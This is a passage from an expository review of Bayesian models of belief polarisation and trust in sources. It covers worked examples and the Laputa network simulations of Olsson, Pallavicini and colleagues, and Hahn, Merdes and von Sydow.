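Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, however close two people are to being certain about what the signals mean, some forms of the remaining uncertainty leave them far apart in the end. For example, suppose one person is almost sure that signals are right about 70 per cent of the time, the other is almost sure that the figure is about 72 per cent, and neither allows much margin. Each also gives a tiny probability to the signals being uninformative. If 70 per cent of the signals turn out to favour one answer, the first person is convinced of it, whereas the second takes the figure as a sign that the signals mean nothing and returns to his original opinion. Each is therefore nearly certain in advance that he will learn the truth and that the other will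 not. If their credences start at 1/3 and 2/3, they will end up at least about a third apart.

The result does not hold for every kind of small uncertainty. In the main family of cases the paper examines, it depends on how quickly the probability of a surprising frequency falls as the frequency gets further from what a person expected. Agreement is fragile if this probability falls slowly, but survives if it falls as fast as the tails of a normal distribution. The paper also shows that when the uncertainty is small enough, the two people's beliefs will be very close for long periods before they drift apart, so an observer during one of those periods would think the disagreement was over.

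Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a person allows that a signal might point the opposite way from what she has always supposed. They defend this assumption with the example of a university president considering a candidate for promotion. She has heard that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. The candidate's three papers in it impress her, and two more would impress her further. But if the candidate had 2,000 papers in the journal, she would start to doubt what she had heard about it.

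A dishonest source may create this problem on purpose. In the model in *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023), a sender who wants people to take the wrong action sends messages that an honest sender could plausibly have sent in a different state of the world. The receivers still disagree after infinitely many messages.

### How exact reasoners can move apart

Exact reasoning can also drive Anna and Clara apart if the acquaintance changes the subject. Suppose he posts that childhood vaccination causes autism and then that the moon landings never happened. Anna has a credence of 0.10 in each claim and Clara 0.90, and both regard the claims as unrelated. They start with the same trust as before. After the two posts, Anna's mean trust is 0.447 and Clara's is 0.785.

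He then posts that the town's water is contaminated, a claim in which Anna and Clara both had a credence of 0.5. For someone at 0.5, the new credence equals her mean trust in the source, so Anna's falls to 0.447 and Clara's rises to 0.785. They had agreed about the water and seen all the same posts, yet one report moved them in opposite directions. Anna's reversal doesn't come from an approximation this time, because the updates are exact.

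Each new post from the acquaintance should also change how much Anna and Clara believe his earlier ones. His first post raised Anna's credence in the vaccine claim from 0.10 to 0.182. When he then denies the moon landings, she has more reason to think him unreliable, and her credence in the vaccine claim falls to 0.118. If his third post makes another claim that she holds at 0.10, her credence in the vaccine claim falls to 0.082, below where it started. Clara, who starts at 0.90 on all three claims, rises to 0.947, 0.962 and then 0.970 on the vaccine claim. By symmetry, each woman's final credence is the same for the other two claims, so the three posts have pushed them further apart on all three. Step-by-step updating misses this effect because it never goes back to a claim after the source has moved on.

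Under joint updating, learning about a source's reliability has no extra effect on a hearer's belief in a single claim, but these results show that across several claims it can determine whether a belief rises or falls. They also show that repeating one assertion is very different from making several. When the acquaintance repeats himself, his posts are either all true or all false, so Anna learns little from them about his general reliability. Several unrelated claims are more like a track record, even if Anna can judge them only by her own opinions.

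#### Different trust from the start

Two people may also begin with different opinions of a source. The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave an early textbook example of how this can make views converge or diverge. A man announces on television that a common drug is unsafe. Three viewers, A, B and C, have credences of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 that it is safe. All three are sure he would make the announcement if the drug were unsafe, but they put the probability that he would make it if the drug were safe at 0.01, 0.3 and 0.99 respectively. Bayes' rule then gives them credences of 0.08, 0.03 and 0.90 that the drug is safe.

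A and B disagreed before the broadcast but now agree. The broadcast also split A and C, who had agreed, because A thinks the man is honest and C thinks he would make the announcement whether or not it was true. No viewer becomes more confident that the drug is safe, because none of them thinks the announcement is more likely if the drug is safe. The example shows how shared evidence can split people who had agreed, but it isn't divergence in the strict sense, which requires beliefs to move in opposite directions.

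Strict divergence can occur even when no one regards a source as anti-reliable. Henderson and Gebharter show this in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, using the Bovens–Hartmann model, where an unreliable source is a randomiser that gives a positive report with probability *a*. A single report can make hearers' trust in the source diverge, but not their credence in the claim.

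Hearers can diverge on the claim itself when two independent sources contradict each other. Let s₁ be a hearer's probability that the source affirming the claim is reliable, and s₂ her probability that the source denying it is. Her credence in the claim falls exactly when:

s₂ / (1 − s₂) > [(1 − a) / a] × s₁ / (1 − s₁)

If a is 0.5, she moves toward the source she trusts more, whatever her own credence in the claim. Two hearers diverge if the one with the higher credence trusts the affirming source more and the other trusts the denying source more.

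In a worked case with two jurors, Alice and Bob, a is 0.4. Alice starts with a credence of 0.75 that the defendant is guilty, and thinks the affirming source is reliable with probability 0.6 and the denying source with probability 0.4. Bob starts at 0.25 and reverses the two reliability probabilities. After both reports, Alice is at 0.87 and Bob at 0.20. If they swap starting credences but keep their opinions of the sources, Alice rises from 0.25 to 0.43 and Bob falls from 0.75 to 0.70, so the same reports bring them closer together.

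Henderson and Gebharter calculate that if every combination of starting opinions were equally likely, two conflicting reports would cause divergence in at most a quarter of cases. The maximum occurs when a is 0.5, and adding more reports does not raise it. But real opinions are unlikely to be spread so evenly. The calculation treats a person's belief in a claim as unrelated to their trust in the sources that affirm it. The example of Anna and Clara suggests that the two are often related, because people who hold several unusual beliefs will come to trust whoever shares them. Divergence could then occur in more than a quarter of cases.

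Henderson and Gebharter doubt that their model explains the 1979 death penalty experiment. In the model, hearers' views cannot diverge if they trust all the sources equally. The participants in the experiment got the two conflicting studies in the same form and had no obvious reason to trust one more than the other in advance.

#### Different background beliefs

Jern and colleagues offer another explanation of that experiment, based on what participants may have believed about expert opinion. Suppose that when most experts are right about the death penalty, a study has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the correct result, and that when most are wrong, their bias makes a study equally likely to point either way. The probability of one study for deterrence followed by one against it is then 0.25 if most experts are wrong, but only 0.09 if most are right. Conflicting studies therefore make it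 more likely that most experts are wrong.

Suppose that Alice thinks the death penalty probably deters crime and that most experts probably deny it. Bob thinks it probably doesn't and that most experts probably say it does. Each takes the conflicting studies as a sign that the experts are wrong, which supports what they already believed. If their credences in deterrence start at 0.8 and 0.2, and their opinions about the experts are equally strong, Alice's credence rises to 0.88 and Bob's falls to 0.12. Jern and colleagues argue that the experiment cannot rule out this kind of reasoning, and so does not prove that the participants were irrational. They do not claim that the participants actually reasoned this way.

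Jern and colleagues tested whether divergence depends on carefully chosen numbers by filling in the probabilities of three suitable networks at random, with 20,000 trials in each simulation. Between about 5 and 12 per cent of trials produced divergence, depending on the network and on how they drew the probabilities. Divergence is therefore not extremely rare in such networks, but the simulations don't measure how often real disagreements have the right structure.

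The researchers also ran an experiment with 417 people in which they could control the background beliefs. Participants saw a chart of how common four diseases were among patients with certain symptoms. The diseases fell into two classes, and participants judged which class a patient's disease belonged to. They then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, the result supporting the favoured class pointed to a common disease and the other result pointed to a rare one. A Bayesian should dismiss the second result as a testing error and become more certain of the favoured class. In another condition, the results should have made a Bayesian less certain, and in a control condition they should have cancelled out.

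When the researchers first asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43 per cent of people in the first condition became more certain, compared with 22 per cent in the control condition. In the second condition, 63 per cent became less certain, compared with 39 per cent in the control. Without that question, both conditions still differed from the control in the same directions, but the most common response in the first condition was, wrongly, to become less certain. People were therefore sensitive to the considerations that matter in exact reasoning, but many did not follow them. The experiment concerned beliefs about diseases and did not test whether people learn to distrust a source that contradicts them.

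### Using the same evidence twice

In the medical task, a Bayesian discounts a test result because it conflicts with what she believes, and ends up holding that belief more strongly. Lord, Ross and Lepper, who ran the death penalty experiment, thought their participants went wrong by taking a similar step. They accepted that people may reasonably doubt a study with an implausible result, but not that people may then use the doubted evidence to support the belief that made them doubt it. Jern and colleagues reply that exact Bayesian reasoning sometimes does use doubted evidence this way.

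Counting the same evidence twice, however, is a mistake. Hsiaw and Cheng study a version of it, which they call "pre-screening", in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*. Someone who pre-screens first uses an expert's statements to judge how credible the expert is. She then treats that judgment as if she had formed it before hearing the statements, and uses it to decide how much weight to give them.

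Anna should weigh the acquaintance's first post by the trust she had before reading it, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2 and a credence of 0.182. If she pre-screens, she first lowers her mean trust to 0.545 because she finds the post implausible, then weighs the post by that lower trust, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and a credence of only 0.118. Clara errs in the other direction. She raises her trust to 0.737 because she agrees with the post, and weighing the post by this higher trust gives her a credence of 0.962 instead of 0.947.

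Step-by-step updating does not make this mistake, because it weighs each report by the trust the hearer had before it arrived. But when a source keeps speaking about the same claim, step-by-step updating also gives the hearer's initial belief too much influence, because it counts that belief more than once. Anna's initial doubt sets her starting odds, and it also lowers her trust in the source, which weakens the source's next post about the same claim.

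The two mistakes should also have similar consequences. Hsiaw and Cheng predict that disagreement about an expert's credibility will cause disagreement about the substance, that first impressions of credibility will have lasting effects, and that a person who trusts an expert too little will find it hard to recover. The reader who heard four affirmations and four denials was also swayed by whatever came first.

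### Why anyone would update step by step

Merdes and colleagues call an agent that updates step by step a "naïve Bayesian". They argue that real people can hardly avoid updating this way, even though it is inexact. Nobody can know in advance everything that a source will say about an issue, so nobody can prepare for every possible series of reports. The alternative would be to remember every past report and, each time a new one came in, start again from one's original credence and original trust. They find this unrealistic as an account of what people do. It would also make a running estimate of a source's reliability pointless, since the hearer would go back to her original trust each time.

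For a single source and a single claim, this defence is weaker than it looks. Anna only needs to count how many posts affirmed the claim and how many denied it, not remember the posts themselves. Alternatively, she could keep two estimates of the acquaintance's reliability, one assuming the claim is true and one assuming it is false. Updating both after each post would give her the exact answer without looking back at earlier posts.

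The defence becomes much stronger when a source speaks about many things. With two claims, Anna would need a separate estimate for each of the four combinations of true and false, and with 20 claims she would need more than a million. Other sources make the problem harder, because each source links the claims it has spoken about, and each claim links the sources that have spoken about it. The sources may also be repeating one another. Simulations of whole networks of agents face the same difficulty. Merdes and colleagues give the amount of computation required as one reason why Olsson's agents update step by step and treat reports from different people as independent.

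They also point out that naive Bayesian methods, which ignore correlations in a similar way, often do surprisingly well in machine learning. That is a reason to test the method before dismissing it, but it doesn't settle the matter, because in Anna's case the approximation gets even the direction of the change wrong.

The approximation's error depends on how firmly the hearer holds her opinion of the source. If Anna had started with the firmer Beta(20,10) trust, four posts would take her to 0.56 step by step and to 0.58 under joint updating, a small difference. With Beta(2,1), the figures are 0.14 and 0.36. The error is therefore largest for sources the hearer knows little about, which is where she most needs a way to judge reliability.

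## Simulated groups that split, and the dispute over the cause

Laputa places many hearers in one network, where each can also be a source for others. They all consider the same claim, which the program treats as true, and update step by step. A hearer may also have a private source, such as an experiment, a book or a person outside the network. Links run in one direction, so a hearer can listen to someone who does not listen back.

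### How a simulation runs

A simulation consists of a series of rounds. In each round:

1. An agent may consult her outside source, which tells her either that the claim is true or that it is false. One setting gives the probability that she consults it, and another gives the probability that its answer is right.
2. She may send a message to the agents who listen to her. The only possible messages are "true" and "false", and a threshold determines which she can send. With a threshold of 0.75, she can say "true" if her credence is at least 0.75 and "false" if it is at most 0.25. Between these values she stays silent.
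3. She updates her credence on everything she heard in the round, and revises her trust in every source that spoke to her, including her own outside source.

The messages don't show how sure the speaker is, so agents with credences of 0.76 and 0.999 send the same message. An agent with a threshold below one half is insincere. With a threshold of 0.25, for example, she says "true" only if her credence in the claim is 0.25 or lower.

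A user can build a single network by hand, or give the program a distribution for each setting and have it generate thousands of networks at random.

### A closed room

In his 2013 study, Olsson generated 1,000 networks in which everyone could hear everyone else and nobody consulted an outside source. Credences started slightly above 0.5, and both the thresholds and the agents' mean trust in each other were centred on about 0.75. After ten rounds, nearly every agent had a credence close to 1.

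The few agents whose credence in the claim is above their threshold for speaking speak first. Their listeners trust them and already lean towards the claim, so each message raises both belief and trust. More agents then pass their thresholds and begin to speak. The group moves further in the direction it already leaned, which is group polarisation in Sunstein's sense, rather than splitting into opposed camps.

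The group received no information about the world during those ten rounds. The agents became certain of a truth because they happened to lean towards it, and Olsson notes that a group leaning the other way would become just as certain of the falsehood. He interprets the messages as new arguments, which would give the agents some reason to keep updating, but he admits that nothing in the model connects the arguments with the results of anyone's inquiry.

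Olsson then changed two of the assumptions, making the agents distrust each other, say the opposite of what they believed, or both:

| | Agents trust each other | Agents distrust each other |
|---|---|---|
| **Speakers are sincere** | Everyone moves towards certainty on the same side | The group splits |
| **Speakers say the opposite of what they believe** | The group splits | Everyone moves towards certainty on the same side |

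The two reversals in the lower right cell cancel out. A speaker who believes the claim says it is false, and a hearer who distrusts her takes this as evidence that it is true.

Olsson says that groups split when people's trust in each other does not match how trustworthy they are. But trustworthiness here has to mean sincerity rather than reliability, because people can misjudge each other's reliability and still end in agreement. This happens in a group that leans towards the falsehood, where sincere speakers are usually wrong and people who trust them misjudge their reliability.

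The evidence for the two splits is also less exact than the evidence for agreement. When running many networks, the program pooled the final credences of all the agents in all of them. If half the pooled credences are near 1 and half near 0, the groups may have split, or each group may have agreed but different groups settled on different answers. Olsson therefore also looked at individual networks that the program displayed during the run, but he gives no figure for how often they split.

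### Two agents who distrust each other

To show how a split develops, Olsson follows two sincere agents who both start by believing the claim. Each has a mean trust of 0.38 in the other. Their threshold for asserting something is 0.58, so each says "true" at a credence of 0.58 or more and "false" at 0.42 or less.

Call them David and Eva, and suppose David starts at 0.75 and Eva at 0.65. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that every message gets through and their trust stays at 0.38. A report of "true" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.38 / 0.62, or 0.61, and a report of "false" has a ratio of 1.63.

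| Round | David says | Eva says | David's credence afterwards | Eva's credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 1 | true | true | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 2 | true | nothing | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 3 | true | false | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 4 | true | false | 0.83 | 0.21 |

In the first round, they agree with each other, which makes both less sure. Eva falls below her threshold and stops speaking, but David keeps speaking, and his next message lowers her confidence in the claim so much that she starts saying "false". David distrusts her, so he takes this as evidence that the claim is true. From then on, each message makes its hearer surer of the opposite, and their beliefs keep moving apart.

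Olsson's own run followed the same course, with some early fluctuation. His agents also revised their trust in each other. Once they disagreed, that trust fell further, because each kept hearing surprising messages from someone they already distrusted. But they would have split even if their trust had never changed, as the table shows.

The split does depend on some difference between David and Eva. If both had started at 0.75, their credences would have fallen to 0.53 after two rounds, and both would have gone silent. In Olsson's simulation, messages did not always get through, so chance alone could create such a difference.

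### Splits in 285 kinds of group

Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2021), in *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents*, tested a much wider range of conditions. Their groups had 50 members, each linked to between 1 and 49 others. Agents varied at random in how often they spoke and how often they consulted their outside sources. Each simulation ran for 30 rounds, and the researchers averaged the results over 20,000 runs.

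Unlike the agents in Olsson's closed room, these agents could learn about the world from outside sources. The sources gave the right answer 60 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. In a normal distribution with these values, about a quarter of sources are right less than half the time. Many agents therefore had a private source that was anti-reliable, whether or not they trusted it.

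The researchers compared five distributions of initial belief:

| Group | Starting credences |
|---|---|
| Undecided | Centred on 0.5 |
| Polarised | Two peaks, at about 0.41 and 0.59 |
| Very polarised | Two peaks, at about 0.30 and 0.70 |
| Suspecting | Centred on 0.65 |
| Very suspecting | Centred on 0.75 |

They combined these with three trust conditions. In the first, agents trusted their outside sources and each other about equally, and the average level of trust varied. In the second, average trust in outside sources stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 while average trust in other agents varied. In the third, average trust in other agents stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 while average trust in outside sources varied. Each condition used 19 ranges for the average that varied, from 0.1–0.2 up to 0.8–0.9. Five distributions, three conditions and 19 ranges make 285 kinds of group.

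The measure of polarisation is the standard deviation of the group's final credences. It is 0 if everyone has the same credence and 0.5 if half the group is certain the claim is true and half is certain it is false. If 90 per cent are certain of one answer and 10 per cent of the other, it is 0.3.

Olsson reports in his 2020 paper that all 285 kinds of group polarised to some degree, most of them to the maximum. Groups that began undecided or polarised ended up as two camps of equal size. The suspecting groups also split, but the camp that believed the truth was larger. Even the very suspecting groups split, although about 95 per cent of their members had leaned towards the truth at the start.

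### The causes they ruled out

Pallavicini and colleagues then looked for the cause. They ruled out network density, the proportion of possible links that exist, and considered three features of how the agents update.

#### Credences stuck at certainty

An agent whose credence reaches exactly 0 or 1 can never change her mind, because one of the two possibilities then has a credence of 0, which stays 0 when Bayes' rule multiplies it. Pallavicini and colleagues concluded that the only effect of this is to make the results stable after a certain point.

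The conclusion seems right about how a split begins, since agents on both sides must become nearly certain before they can get stuck. It leaves open whether some of the splits would have lasted without this feature. In exact arithmetic, no finite number of fallible reports can bring a credence to 1, so the agents presumably get there because the computer rounds their credences. Enough contrary messages could still bring back an agent at 0.999999, but not one rounded up to 1.

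#### Repeated messages

Pallavicini and colleagues also tested whether the split comes from counting repeated messages as fresh evidence. They required agents to get a new result from their outside source before speaking again. Every group still reached maximal polarisation within 30 rounds.

This rules out mere repetition by one speaker, but the setting still allows another kind of double counting. Assaad and Hahn (2024), in *Rational Polarization*, point out that two people's reports may rest on the same evidence, and that a hearer who treats the reports as independent counts this evidence twice.

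Suppose Ben is undecided, and Anna tells him that a claim is true. If he trusts her at 0.75, his credence rises to 0.75. He then gets evidence against the claim from his outside source, which he trusts at 0.6, and his credence falls only to 0.67. This evidence meets the requirement for new evidence even though it counts against the claim, so if his threshold is 0.6, he tells Clara that the claim is true. Clara has also heard this from Anna. If Clara was undecided and trusts both of them at 0.75, her credence rises to 0.9. She has counted two reports in favour of the claim, but Ben believed it only because of Anna's report.

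Assaad and Hahn think this is a serious problem for Laputa. Agents come to trust those who agree with them, then repeatedly reassure each other and lose track of the evidence they started with. In Assaad and Hahn's view, this is why the agents move so quickly to credences of 0 or 1.

Olsson had already conceded in 2013 that treating sources as independent would disconnect agents from reality after a few rounds. He defended the assumption partly by saying that nobody had given a reason to think it distorts the results in a particular direction. Assaad and Hahn's argument provides such a reason, since counting the same evidence more than once makes credences too extreme. But double counting does not by itself explain why agents end up on different sides, because in the closed room it brought everyone to the same side.

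#### Trust updating

When Pallavicini and colleagues switched off belief-based trust updating, the groups still polarised. This is the hardest result to reconcile with the view that such updating causes polarisation. They found that trust updating "speeds up an already existing process".

This evidence is weaker than the main results. The program does not automatically collect statistics when trust updating is off, so the researchers had to gather the data by hand, and they note that these runs do not have the same statistical standing as the original experiment. Still, there is no good reason to doubt the finding, because David and Eva's credences also split while their trust stayed at 0.38, and that split follows from Bayes' rule alone.

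But switching off trust updating leaves the agents' initial distrust in place. It freezes the trust each agent started with, rather than giving every source the same reliability. An agent who begins with a mean trust of 0.3 in a neighbour keeps that distrust for all 30 rounds, and every message from this neighbour moves her belief away from what the message claims.

### Olsson's explanation

Olsson argues in his 2020 paper that this initial distrust causes the split. The beliefs of two agents who disagree about whether to trust a source can diverge after a single report, as Mary's and John's did. This requires only the rule for updating belief, so it is unsurprising that groups still split when trust updating is switched off. Olsson's explanation resembles Jern and colleagues' account of how background beliefs can make people's views diverge.

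Pallavicini and colleagues had considered and rejected this kind of explanation. They argued that the split could not depend on particular prior assumptions, because it appeared in more than 200 different groups. They proposed instead that the agents fail to treat disagreement as a reason to doubt their own competence. This proposal mainly concerns whether the agents are rational.

Their argument from the number of groups would be convincing if some of those groups had started without distrust. They do not report how many agents began with trust below one half, but the settings in their appendix make it possible to estimate the share. They drew each agent's mean trust in a source from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is wide on a scale from 0 to 1. Taking the middle of each range as the average, and leaving out values below 0 or above 1, gives the following shares:

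| Range of average trust | Share of trust values below one half |
|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2 | About 95 per cent |
| 0.5–0.6 | About 40 per cent |
| 0.8–0.9 | About 5 per cent |

In two of the three trust conditions, average trust in either outside sources or other agents was always between 0.5 and 0.6. So in 190 of the 285 kinds of group, agents started out distrusting at least about 40 per cent of their outside sources or of the agents they listened to. In the other 95, the share ranged from about 5 to 95 per cent. The study varied the amount of distrust but never removed it, so the large number of groups does not count against Olsson's explanation.

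A unanimous message can create a dissenting minority even if nobody revises their trust. Suppose each hearer listens to 11 speakers and has a 40 per cent chance of distrusting any one of them. She puts the reliability of those she trusts at 0.7 and of those she distrusts at 0.3, which makes all the reports equally strong evidence, for or against the claim. If all 11 say that the claim is true, a hearer who distrusts six or more of them will lower her credence. This will happen to about a quarter of hearers.

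If the chance of distrusting a speaker is only 5 per cent, fewer than one hearer in 100,000 will distrust six or more of the 11. Olsson's explanation is therefore less convincing for the groups with the highest trust, at least if trust stays frozen. These groups could instead split because agents do not all hear the same speakers. In an undecided group, about half the speakers say "true" and half say "false", and chance determines which ones each agent hears in a given round. A hearer who trusts everyone at 0.85 and hears four more affirmations than denials multiplies her odds that the claim is true by about 1,000. In the same round, her neighbour may hear four more denials than affirmations and become almost certain of the opposite.

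Assaad's *Multi-Option Polarization* distinguishes these two routes to polarisation in general terms. Agents may interpret the same evidence differently, as in Olsson's explanation, or receive different evidence. Members of the groups in Pallavicini and colleagues' study differed in both ways, since they disagreed about whom to trust, consulted different outside sources and listened to different people. The study cannot show how much each difference contributed to polarisation.

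Olsson also overstates the role of expectation in causing the split. He attributes the split to a rule that updates credences according to whether a message is expected, together with the possibility that a source is systematically wrong. But in his equations, expectation decides only whether trust rises or falls. When trust updating is switched off, an agent's prior belief doesn't affect whether she treats a report as evidence for or against a claim, and any split comes entirely from Bayes' rule and a difference in trust.

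### What a split requires

For a group to split, its agents must differ in a way that makes the total evidence point in different directions for different agents. Distrust of some sources is enough, but it isn't always necessary. Hahn and colleagues found that some networks split even when every agent permanently trusted every source at 0.66, provided the agents communicated. The runs with frozen trust show that belief-based trust updating isn't necessary either.

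For both sides to reach near-certainty, the agents must also keep treating messages as new and independent evidence. The double counting that Assaad and Hahn describe brings them to near-certainty quickly. Falling trust between the camps helps to maintain the split before credences are rounded to 0 or 1, and the rounding then makes it permanent.

Trust updating can change which sources an agent distrusts, as well as speed up a split. Anna came to distrust her acquaintance only because he kept disagreeing with her, and if her trust had been frozen, she would have ended up believing him. Such distrust follows existing disagreements, whereas the initial distrust in Pallavicini and colleagues' simulations was unrelated to what the source would say.

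Updating trust can also repair distrust between people who agree. Suppose two sincere agents both start at a credence of 0.8, with a threshold of 0.58 and a mean trust in each other of 0.38, as in Olsson's example. If their trust stays fixed, both credences fall to 0.48 after three exchanges, and the agents fall silent. But if they revise their trust and are very unsure of it at first, with a standard deviation of about 0.24, each comes to trust the other more for saying what she already believes. After two exchanges their credences have fallen to 0.68, but their mean trust has risen to 0.51. From then on, each message raises both belief and trust, and both agents become certain.

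## Updating trust compared with keeping it fixed

When researchers switched off trust updating in Laputa, the agents kept any distrust they had started with. Comparing updating agents with fixed-trust agents that all give every source the same reliability is a better test of what trust updating does. Ulrike Hahn, Christoph Merdes and Momme von Sydow made this comparison first for single hearers and then for groups.

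### One hearer and ten reports

In the 2018 study by Hahn and colleagues, each hearer started with a credence of 0.5 in one claim, received ten reports about it from one source, and talked to nobody else. Hearers who updated their trust began with the same Beta(2,1) trust as Anna, while those with fixed trust put the source's reliability at 0.66 throughout. Merdes and colleagues describe the design in detail. The source's true reliability varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and so did the *base rate*, the probability that the claim was true in a given run. The researchers ran each of the 441 combinations 1,000 times. They scored a hearer by the squared difference between her final credence and the truth, counted as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. A lower score is better, and a hearer who never moves from 0.5 scores 0.25.

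Agents that updated their trust in the source scored almost the same as agents that kept it fixed, and slightly worse when the source was right more often than wrong. Merdes and colleagues also tested agents that used a step-by-step version of the Bovens–Hartmann model. These had nearly the same accuracy as Olsson's agents, so the disappointing result doesn't come from the details of Olsson's equations.

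One reason updating trust can hurt is that it gives early mistakes too much influence. Suppose a claim is true and seven of a source's ten reports are correct. An agent with a fixed trust of 2/3 ends with 0.94 confidence in the claim, whatever the order of the reports. An agent who updates her trust ends at 0.98 if the seven correct reports come first, but at 0.63 if the three wrong ones do. These two extreme orders are equally likely, but the first reduces squared error by only 0.003 compared with fixed trust, while the second increases it by 0.14.

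Neither kind of agent could cope with an anti-reliable source. This is more surprising for the updating agents, because Olsson's equations allow for such sources. Suppose a claim is true and the source always denies it. The hearer starts with mild trust in the source, so the first denial lowers her credence in the claim to 0.33. She now thinks the claim is probably false, so the second denial raises her trust in the source. After ten denials she is almost certain that the claim is false and trusts the source highly. A perfectly reliable source would have sent her the same reports if the claim were false, so she could not have told the two sources apart.

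Starting with a mean trust of exactly 0.5 would not help either, since she would then learn nothing from the reports.

### Knowing how often such claims are true

The hearer needs some other information about the claim, such as the base rate for claims of that kind. In a second set of runs, the agents knew the base rate and used it as their starting credence. If 95 per cent of claims of a certain kind are true, for example, the hearer starts at 0.95 and has good reason to distrust a source that keeps denying such claims.

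At base rates near 0 or 1, the updating agents' trust came close to the source's true reliability, even when the source was anti-reliable (right less than half the time). With anti-reliable sources, their beliefs also became noticeably more accurate than those of fixed-trust agents. Suppose an agent starts with a credence of 0.95 in a true claim, and the source denies the claim in nine of ten reports. A fixed-trust agent's credence falls to about 0.07, while an updating agent soon comes to distrust the source and keeps her correct belief. Anna benefits in the same way when she distrusts her acquaintance, because her low credence in the vaccine claim is well founded.

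Even so, large errors remained for many combinations of base rate and reliability. When the base rate was extreme and the source was very reliable, updating agents who knew the base rate did worse than both fixed-trust agents and updating agents who didn't know it. In the example, one claim in twenty is false, and an accurate source will keep denying a false claim. The hearer has a credence of only 0.05 in that denial, so she comes to distrust the source just as she would a liar. Merdes and colleagues compared the agents who knew the base rate with one that ignores all reports and always answers with the base rate, and found that the two behave very similarly at the extremes.

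Updating trust in a source fails systematically in unfavourable conditions, but it can do better than a fixed guess if the hearer's background knowledge is accurate enough (Merdes 2018, *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, the published code for the simulations).

### Fifty agents over fifty steps

These single hearers could not exchange views with anyone. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn followed the beliefs of 50 agents in a *small-world network*, in which most links join near neighbours and a few reach across the group. Each agent had two neighbours, and each link had a 20 per cent chance of being a random long-distance one.

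The claim was always true, and the agents started with the same credence and trust as the single hearers. At each step, an agent had a 10 per cent chance of receiving a piece of evidence from the world. If she was more than 80 per cent sure that the claim was true, or that it was false, she had a 25 per cent chance of telling her neighbours. The researchers set the reliability of the evidence from the world at 0.33, 0.66, 0.80 or 0.90, and ran the model 100 times at each level, with 50 steps per run.

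The study compared four kinds of agent. Some agents updated their trust in sources and others kept it fixed, and each type had a communicating version and a shadow version. *Shadow agents* received the same evidence from the world as their communicating counterparts but neither spoke nor listened.

With these settings, a shadow agent receives only about five pieces of evidence in the whole run. If the reliability is 0.66, there is a 22 per cent chance that most of the five are wrong. A shadow agent with fixed trust would have an average credence of only about 0.69 after five pieces.

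In the individual runs that von Sydow and colleagues present for this reliability, the shadow agents' beliefs were widely spread, especially those of the updating agents. Communication often, but not always, brought a group's members closer together. In one run, a group of communicating updaters started off in the wrong direction but came back to the truth. A second group split partially, and a third split into two stable camps.

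But communication made groups differ more from each other, especially when agents updated their trust. Fifty isolated agents make independent mistakes, which largely cancel out in the group's average. Communicating agents pass their mistakes on, so one whole group may become convinced of the truth while another group's beliefs stay far from it.

When the evidence had a reliability of 0.33, the results were almost a mirror image of those for 0.66, and the average belief moved towards the falsehood. As with the single hearers, updating trust did not help agents discover that their evidence was anti-reliable.

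### How the updating agents lose their lead

At a reliability of 0.66, the communicating updaters were well ahead in average credence in the truth after about 20 steps, followed by the communicating fixed-trust agents, the updating shadow agents and the fixed-trust shadow agents. But the communicating fixed-trust agents overtook the communicating updaters before the run ended.

The updaters start faster because agreement makes them trust each other more, which gives their next messages more effect. Some of them may also have begun to speak slightly earlier, because two agreeing reports take an updating agent to a credence of 0.80, the threshold for speaking, but take an agent with a fixed trust of 0.66 only to 0.79.

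Groups that update trust fall behind later because their average belief in the claim stops rising before it reaches 1. In some runs, part of the group remains convinced that the claim is false. Von Sydow and colleagues attribute this to reversal, in which each camp comes to treat the other's messages as support for its own view.

The difference between the two kinds of agent is clearest at the border between two camps. An agent there who wrongly believes that the claim is false has one neighbour in each camp. If her trust is fixed, her neighbours' messages cancel out on average, so the evidence from the world determines which way her belief moves. That evidence favours the truth by about two to one, so she will tend to change sides eventually. The next agent along is then at the border, and the mistaken camp gradually shrinks.

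If she updates her trust, she has probably learned to distrust the neighbour who disagrees with her, so both neighbours push her towards the falsehood. Over 100 steps, they would together send her about 50 messages, while she would get about ten pieces of evidence from the world. The right pieces would outnumber the wrong ones by only about three, and even that may not help her, because she can come to distrust her outside source just as she can a neighbour.

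Groups with fixed trust can also fail to recover and stay split, as in the simulations by Hahn and colleagues. An agent deep inside a mistaken camp hears only from mistaken neighbours, whose messages easily outnumber the evidence from the world. But such a camp can shrink from its edges, where agents also hear from outsiders. When agents update their trust, those at the edges come to distrust outsiders, which helps keep the camp from shrinking.

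At reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90, the fixed-trust agents caught up with the updaters' early lead but did not visibly overtake them, and at 0.90 all the communicating updaters eventually reached the truth. A mistaken camp can form only if some agents start out with misleading evidence, and fewer do when the evidence is more accurate. At a reliability of 0.66, the first two pieces of evidence from the world are both wrong for about six agents in a group of 50. At 0.80 this happens to about two agents, and at 0.90 to about one agent in every two groups.

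### What would happen after the fiftieth step

Von Sydow and colleagues predict that in the long run the order of the four kinds of agent at a reliability of 0.66 will be completely reversed:

| Kind of agent | Rank after about 20 steps (simulated) | Rank in the long run (predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating, updating | 1 | 4 |
| Communicating, fixed trust | 2 | 3 |
| Shadow, updating | 3 | 2 |
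| Shadow, fixed trust | 4 | 1 |

Only part of this reversal occurred in the simulations. The communicating agents with fixed trust overtook the communicating agents that updated their trust. But after 50 steps the shadow agents were still behind both, and the shadow agents that updated their trust were still slightly ahead of those that kept it fixed. In their discussion, von Sydow and colleagues describe the whole reversal as if they had observed it, but elsewhere they say they had not simulated the shadow agents overtaking the others.

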